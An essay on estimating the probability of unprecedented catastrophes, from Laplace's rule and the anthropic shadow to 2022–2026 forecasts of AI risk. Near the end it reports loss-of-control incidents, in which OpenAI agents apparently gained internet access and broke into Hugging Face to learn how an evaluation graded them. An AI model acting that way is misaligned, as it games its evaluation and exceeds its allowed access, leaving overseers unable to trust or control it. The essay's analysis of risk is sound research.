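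In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published a rule that can be used to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Suppose the event could have happened on each of *n* past occasions but never did, and that beforehand every value of its probability seemed equally likely. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens on the next occasion, and a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it happens at least once in the next *m* occasions.

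The other formula, the "rule of three", gives an upper limit for the probability instead of a best guess. The limit is the probability *p* at which there would be a 1-in-20 chance of seeing no events in *n* trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound.

No one has used a nuclear weapon in war for roughly 80 years. For a record of that length, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the next year and 10/91, or about 11%, for the next decade. The upper bound is about 3.7% a year, because an event with that probability, which would happen every 27 years on average, has a 1-in-20 chance of not happening for 80 years. Most people would call such a danger unheard of, and few would guess that it could be so frequent.

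Laplace's starting assumption is odd because, with no record, his rule gives anything a one-half chance, including an alien landing. Another common starting assumption gives 0.6% instead of 1.2% after 80 years without an event. Anyone with good independent reasons to think a danger is much rarer should use them, because 80 years without the event will hardly change that view. The formulas are most useful for correcting people who treat a short clean record as proof of safety.

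NASA's managers made this mistake with the space shuttle. The philosopher Huw Price recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the managers told the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per launch, and NASA would have needed some 300,000 launches without a catastrophic failure to support the managers' figure. By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

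A long enough record without a catastrophe can be strong evidence that the risk is low. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated the highest plausible chance that some natural event will wipe out humanity. Because adding up known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out undiscovered ones, they relied on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 a year. They used a much stricter standard, ruling out only rates that made such a long survival about a million times less likely than a very low rate would. This still put the annual risk below 1 in 14,000, which is less than 1% a century.

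This bound does not depend on imagination, because it covers even natural hazards that nobody has thought of. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that no similar bound covers dangers our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

### A new kind of hijacker

Both formulas assume that the unknown probability was the same on every past occasion and will be the same on the next one. Hijacking shows how badly this assumption can fail. The criminologists Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero counted 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide between 1931 and 2003, more than 1,000 of them before September 2001. No hijackers in those earlier attempts had succeeded in using an airliner as a weapon against a target on the ground. With 1,000 attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 0.1% chance that the next hijackers would succeed, and the upper bound is 0.3%.

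On 11 September, the hijackers of all four aircraft tried to crash them into buildings. If each hijacking had independently had a 0.3% chance of being such an attack, the odds against all four being one would have been about 12 billion to one.

The record of past hijackings was a good guide to the people who had carried them out, most of whom meant to survive. Al Qaeda's hijackers did not, and al Qaeda had never hijacked an airliner before. For hijackers of this kind, the number of past observations, *n*, was zero, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half and the rule of three gives no upper bound.

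An analyst could instead have used al Qaeda's past attacks as the reference class. By the end of 2000, al Qaeda had attacked two American embassies and the USS Cole, each time with bombers who were prepared to die. Laplace's rule gives an event that has happened *s* times in *n* occasions a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three times out of three, that is an 80% chance that the next attackers would be prepared to die too. For an al Qaeda hijacking, the formula therefore gives 0.1% if the analyst counts past hijackings and 80% if the analyst counts past al Qaeda attacks.

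The right category is easy to choose in hindsight. The FAA's analysts had some reason to group Bin Ladin's men with earlier hijackers, but they could not determine by calculation whether that was right. They had to judge whether these men wanted the same things as the earlier hijackers, and even a thousand past cases could not help them do that. TEPCO's engineers faced a similar choice when they decided which stretches of coast to include in their count.

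### Records that only survivors can read

The absence of a past catastrophe might also mislead if nobody could have survived one to observe it. No human will ever find evidence that humanity died out. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because people can only collect evidence that is compatible with someone being there to collect it.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that this filter makes us underestimate the worst natural hazards. In its simplest example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if it does. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 would have no eruption and 500 would have one, but people would survive on only 50 of the latter. Of the 550 planets with people left, 50 would have an eruption in their past, or one in 11. An estimate based on those 550 planets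 would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

This factor grows with the deadliness of the event, without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in past frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone. The "shadow" in their title is the part of history that no survivor could see. They thought it might cover large asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, where estimates of their frequency rely mainly on traces left on Earth.

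The argument probably fails. *Against Anthropic Shadow* argued that the naive method of estimating these risks is probably fine, and *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) explains why more fully. Survivors are likely to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but a species that has survived for a long time is also much more likely to live on a planet where eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out.

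Suppose geologists find one eruption in 11 periods, and the true rate must be either one in 11 or one in two. If we take survival for granted, the record favours the high rate by about four to one, because survivors at that rate will have had unusually few eruptions. But the chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39% at the low rate and only 0.14% at the high one, which favours the low rate by about 280 to one. Combining the two gives odds of 72 to one in favour of the low rate, exactly what geologists would get if eruptions were harmless and they had simply counted them.

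Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, and an Earthling could not have, but both now have the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion from it. The argument is weakest in how it treats the further fact that one is the Earthling and not the Martian. Thomas thinks this fact has no bearing on the rate of eruptions, but expects some philosophers to disagree about how the number of observers affects ordinary reasoning about chance. Philosophers are still working on that question. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a method that uses all the evidence a person has, and find that it hardly matters which observers one counts as long as the group is large enough. They apply the method to life on other planets, not to extinction.

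Selection effects matter less in practice than the argument suggests. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound by supposing that humans needed time to become capable of studying their past. In the simplest version of this model, even extremely slow development raised the strictest bound by only about a fifth. The bias became severe only if that development took a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years, which they found implausible. Selection effects matter even less for a technology a few decades old, because surviving it for so short a time provides little evidence about its danger anyway.

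### The chance that a reassuring argument is wrong

When the record is short, reassurance has to rest on an argument that the danger is impossible or extremely unlikely. Physicists have made several such arguments about particle colliders, which critics feared might produce a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that a physicist named Mangano told an Oxford conference that the chance of a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was less than 10^−40.

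Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability that matters is then

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not-*A*) × P(not-*A*).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the reader's two figures gives a one in a million chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens. This is 1,000 times the report's own figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the experts have made a mistake.

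A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is at the low end of the range from a study of biomedical journals cited by Ord and colleagues. The study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Mistakes can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a sound theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

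The formula has a serious weakness. Nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate. If a collider's safety report turns out to be flawed, we are left with whatever we would have believed about the danger without it. They discuss the objection that, by their reasoning, we could not even rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that nobody can describe how it would, so dropping the pencil is as likely to save the world as to destroy it. The formula therefore matters most when someone has proposed a plausible mechanism for the disaster.

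Their best example of a flawed safety argument is also less certain than it looked in 2008. The safety case for an American collider relied on the survival of the Moon and stars, which cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years. In 2005, five years after the collider started up, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the case ignored observation selection. Their new estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right, the physicists' case did not need the correction. The episode still supports the general point, since able people have disagreed for about 20 years over whether the argument was sound.

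The same reasoning applies to more familiar dangers, such as hijacking. Suppose the FAA's analysts had been 90% sure that al Qaeda wanted to bargain, and had thought there was a one in three chance that hijackers with other aims would crash the plane. They would then have put the risk for any al Qaeda hijacking at 3% or more, about ten times the upper bound from the hijacking record. These numbers are invented, but the analysts could have supplied their own, and almost any doubt they had about al Qaeda's motives would have affected the estimate more than the thousand earlier cases.

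### Can anyone put a number on extinction from AI?

AI has never caused human extinction or anything close to it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should therefore ignore estimates of its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by citing past cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgment.

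Asteroid experts can combine the first two. They can count thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can use physics and nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, notes that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to current AI, not to the future systems people fear. Relying on that count would repeat the mistake of judging al Qaeda by earlier hijackers.

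Without a precedent, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a good record on ordinary questions would not show who is right about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

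Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in 100, so the difference barely affects the overall score. Someone who looked only at the rare events would need far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happens, the result suggests, by the rule of three, that the estimates are too high. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be detected, though less easily than ordinary error. The more serious difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting 300 other rare events might not carry over to AI.

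They are right that no one has a well-founded figure for extinction from AI, but this counts against low figures as much as high ones. They don't address whether estimates might be too low, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI, and they think a liberal state should not limit freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. That is a defensible principle about who has to justify coercion, but it is not evidence that the risk is small. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This too is a probability estimate about something that has never happened, and it has no better reference class than the estimates they criticize.

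*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities partly because they make people accountable. Others can check and dispute "2%" more easily than "a serious risk" or "mere speculation". This is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are reliable.

### How unlikely must a catastrophe be before we can ignore it?

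Price had already offered a way to proceed without agreed numbers, in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, a principle he sums up as "big bang, low bar". If wrongly dismissing a danger could lead to billions of deaths, the burden of proof falls mainly on those who want to dismiss it.

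Price takes a rough limit from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatened the whole species. The comparison is loose, because people take millions of flights a year and it is unclear what counts as a single "flight" for AI. But even a loose limit is hard to meet once we allow that an argument for safety may be flawed. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of an argument that AI cannot cause extinction, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument failed. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, or 100 times the limit. To get below the limit, they would have to replace the 1% with a figure below one in 10,000, and that figure would be as much of a guess as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

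The principle can also make it impossible to dismiss any catastrophe that someone describes. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the lives at stake, NASA's target of 1 in 100,000 for seven astronauts becomes about 1 in 100 trillion for eight billion people. No argument about the future is reliable enough to show that a risk is that small. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets your wallet by threatening a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to outweigh the money.

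Price accepts that this worry is reasonable and gives two answers. One is to rely on people with relevant expertise, which rules out the mugger but not the concern about AI, since many leading AI researchers share it. The other is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This second answer is weaker because it assumes the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Price does not need it, however, because his argument requires only that experts have described a plausible mechanism and that nobody has shown it to be extremely unlikely.

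He also answers the complaint that AI risk has no objective probabilities. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and they still had to advise on whether to launch. Choosing to do nothing also depends on some view of the odds. But the engineers knew far more about their seals than anyone knows about future AI, so the comparison supports using rough expert judgment more than it supports any particular judgment about AI.

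A low threshold for taking a danger seriously does not settle what to do about it. If restricting AI might itself make a catastrophe more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then that risk has to be judged by the same low threshold. False alarms also do harm. Price has a strong case for studying the danger and against ridiculing those who do, but he would need further argument to justify halting anything.

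### The dispute since 2024

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if we do not know whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, in the same category. But astronomers took the 2% chance seriously and kept measuring. They could also expect an answer years before the asteroid arrived, while nobody can promise that research on AI will finish in time.

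Other researchers have tried to produce better estimates without waiting for a disaster. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the problem is not only that probabilities are missing, but that no one has yet identified some of the harms AI might cause. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They base this proposal on the Treasury's yearly exercise for terrorism insurers, whose 2024 scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

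In that exercise, however, insurers estimate the losses from an attack, not its likelihood. They know what buildings in Atlanta are worth but have no comparable knowledge of how often AI systems will escape control. The proposal would probably add more to the list of dangers than to our knowledge of their probabilities.

A lasting loss of human control over AI has never happened, but since 2026 analysts have had smaller losses of control to count. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a series of cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. These incidents weaken the claim that AI risk has no relevant past cases. They do not yet supply a probability, because nobody knows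 how the frequency of such incidents falls as their severity rises, whereas asteroid experts know this about impacts.

By November 2026 the two sides agreed on more than their earlier writing suggests. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called for a broad set of defences against AI risks, with most emphasis on society's ability to absorb shocks, and announced a research organisation to gather evidence on AI's progress and effects. Someone who accepts "big bang, low bar" could support all of this. The harder disagreement is over limits on who may build powerful AI. *AI as Normal Technology* rejected such limits because they would concentrate power and create single points of failure, but conceded that the open alternative could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

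## Do skilled forecasters underrate AI outcomes without precedent?

When a danger has no precedent, governments can still consult people with a record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists who have been unusually accurate over short periods. Most earned the title in tournaments about world politics, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stayed accurate for several years. They tend to start from a base rate and adjust it. That suits elections and border disputes, but since 2022 AI has repeatedly done things no machine had done before.

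Superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress more than AI experts did. By their own reasoning, faster progress should make their estimates of the risk of catastrophe several times higher, but still lower than the experts' estimates.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts, and most of the experts specialized in a particular danger such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute has also published those numbers the other way round. This discrepancy does not affect the medians.

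The forecasters worked in four stages, writing down their own estimates and reasons, arguing in teams and revising. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. This is weak evidence for the lower estimates, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group.

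The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

Several teams argued for low estimates, reasoning that an AI would find it very hard to kill nearly everyone because millions of people live in remote places it would have little reason to search. One team thought the record of human survival implied a very low risk, even on the most generous reading of the base rate. One participant recalled that many superforecasters also suspected AI was being overhyped again, as it had been for decades.

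The experts' figure has problems too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material also listed earlier estimates, several of them 5%, which may have pulled answers towards that number. The way a question is asked can also change the answers. In a related survey of the public, a different way of asking lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

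### How the first forecasts turned out

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

| AI result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
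|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives 2.3% to an event that then happens has not necessarily made a mistake, because about one in 43 such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four results had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 under the experts'. But they were far from independent, since faster progress in language models could have produced all four. If we treat them as a single surprise and use only the olympiad result, the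 evidence favours the experts by a little under four to one.

On the climate questions, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts on both subjects, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. A general rule to expect more disruption would have made their climate forecasts worse, even though it would have helped on AI.

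Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend formula, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula.

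The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to learn whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were. This counts against both dismissing the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe merely because they misjudged the olympiad and relying on those estimates because superforecasters are good at world politics. With only 38 questions, however, the institute might have missed a modest relationship.

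### Eight weeks of argument

Some critics suspected that the two groups had disagreed because participants made little effort or had barely encountered the arguments about AI. To test this, the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI experts whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Neither group was a random sample.

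The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly moved closer. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

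The sceptics could easily imagine powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow, and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of terrible outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

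Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the gap to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which made a rapid extinction look very unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, humans above all, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. As with the choice of a reference class for al Qaeda's hijackers, no calculation could settle which history applied. Neither history fits AI exactly, because almost all of the sceptics' history comes from a world in which nothing was smarter than people, and the animals in the concerned group's history had not built their rival and could not try to restrain it.

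The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They had reason to, since an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely, holds only about a third of the time. But one third is some 270 times the sceptics' 0.12%. To get that low by doubting the argument alone, they would have to give each step only about a 26% chance. Real arguments about AI do not divide so neatly, and there may be several routes to the same disaster. Still, the arithmetic suggests that much of the sceptics' low estimate came from their assumption that change would be slow.

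The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their minds. Karger, the institute's research director, gave the main example in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, so they did not expect to change their minds. Mostly for this reason, even the best of the questions that would resolve by 2030 could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

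Waiting for a demonstration is sensible if a limited one is likely to come well before a catastrophe. That follows from the sceptics' belief in slow change, but people who expect sudden change can't count on it. The sceptics didn't think their low estimates justified doing nothing. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. A gap of more than a hundredfold in the estimates may therefore matter less than it seems for a government deciding whether to take precautions.

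### The 2026 panels

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute says the panel includes 339 experts, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The superforecasters on this panel no longer expect slower progress than the experts do. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, reports the panel's answers from April and May to questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as the human. In both groups, the median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did agree, the median expert expected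 this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate two years sooner than experts did.

In the summer of 2025, superforecasters most often predicted that by 2040 AI would be a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Nine months later, they most often predicted that it would be a technology of the century, like electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did.

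Even the new forecasts soon looked low. The median forecasts were that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of up to about three and a half hours with 80% success. While the survey was still open, METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached three hours and six minutes.

In October 2026, Todd (2026) found the same error in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who sits on the panel, had also underestimated progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

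The largest surprise came in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which are seven of the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven. The 2025 panel did better, since its median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

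Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on national output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. AI systems can do remarkable mathematics, but most of the economy has so far changed little. Anyone who had inferred upheaval directly from benchmark scores would have been wrong, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on a similar inference from what AI can do to what will happen in the world.

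The panel's latest questions about catastrophe ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years depended heavily on the speed of progress:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
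| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means that AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Without assuming either scenario, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. This may not mean that experts have become less worried, because the institute recruited a different and larger group. The published highlights don't include superforecaster medians for these outcomes, so they don't show whether superforecasters have revised their views on catastrophe as they have on progress.

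Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was more likely than experts did. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. They are evidently willing to forecast serious harm from AI, but in 2022 they were most cautious about forecasting the outcomes least like anything on record.

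Other experts have given much higher figures. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They answered in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%. But "catastrophic" in the MIT study almost certainly covers far smaller harms than the death of a tenth of humanity, since its list of risks runs from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

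### Estimates since July 2026

In July 2026, a month after the panel answered those questions, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything they had seen in 2023, though it didn't show that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. No human panel seems to have published comparable estimates of catastrophe collected since then, so it is unclear whether the break-in changed the sceptics' views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the panel's next survey, which closed on 7 July and asked about benefits.

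Individuals have continued to estimate the risk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop developing the most advanced AI. People with very different estimates of the risk could share that policy view.

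The newest systematic estimates come from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports forecasts from four leading models on 10 September 2026. The median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, again defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity, were 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times the human experts' medians from the early summer. Estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% across the models.

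AI models now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin well within chance. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that nobody yet knows how quickly this skill fades on less conventional questions. The same is true of human superforecasters. The models have probably also read much of the writing on AI risk, so their higher figures are not fully independent evidence, and we can't treat the difference between June and September as a reaction to the break-in.

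### From missed progress to missed danger

The link between underestimating AI and underestimating its dangers is clearest in biology. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Their own estimates therefore suggest that the risk was higher than they had thought.

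The same method works for the superforecasters of 2022. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters now think AGI is more likely than not to arrive by 2070. The definitions differ and the people are not all the same, but anyone who held both views should have an estimate well above 0.225% and approaching 1%. Correcting a single mistake about the speed of progress therefore raises the estimate a lot, but it remains below the 2% that the AI experts gave in that survey, and well below the 6% they gave if AGI arrived by 2070. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it, and olympiad medals are little evidence on either question.

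The forecasting record therefore shows the risk of using base rates that only count how often an event has happened before. AI had won no gold medals at the olympiad before 2025, so counting past medals would have given a low probability for that year however fast AI was improving. Past data on the rate of improvement could have supported a higher forecast. Todd attributes some of his own errors to forecasting a rate between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. But many trends do slow down, and people who expected carbon capture to take off were wrong.

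None of this directly tests the estimates of catastrophe, and waiting will hardly help. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.38% will have given survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who put it at 3% will have given it 97%. Seventy-eight years of survival would therefore favour the first forecaster over the second by odds of only about 1.03 to 1.

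## Do catastrophic AI scenarios face the same barrier with the public and governments?

Voters and governments have to decide now how seriously to take the danger of an AI catastrophe, which has never happened and which forecasters disagree about. Before 9/11, a few officials warned their colleagues about al Qaeda, but most didn't believe in the threat. AI catastrophe is much better known than al Qaeda was in 2000. Almost everyone can picture some version of it, and many people say they worry about it. In 2026 a British prime minister and the leading journal of China's Communist Party both warned about it, but binding rules have come more slowly.

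### Skynet

Before anyone had built an electronic computer, writers were already describing machines that wipe out humanity. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921 and the source of the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt and leave one human alive. The version most people know today is Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. People disagree about how such stories have affected the public's judgment.

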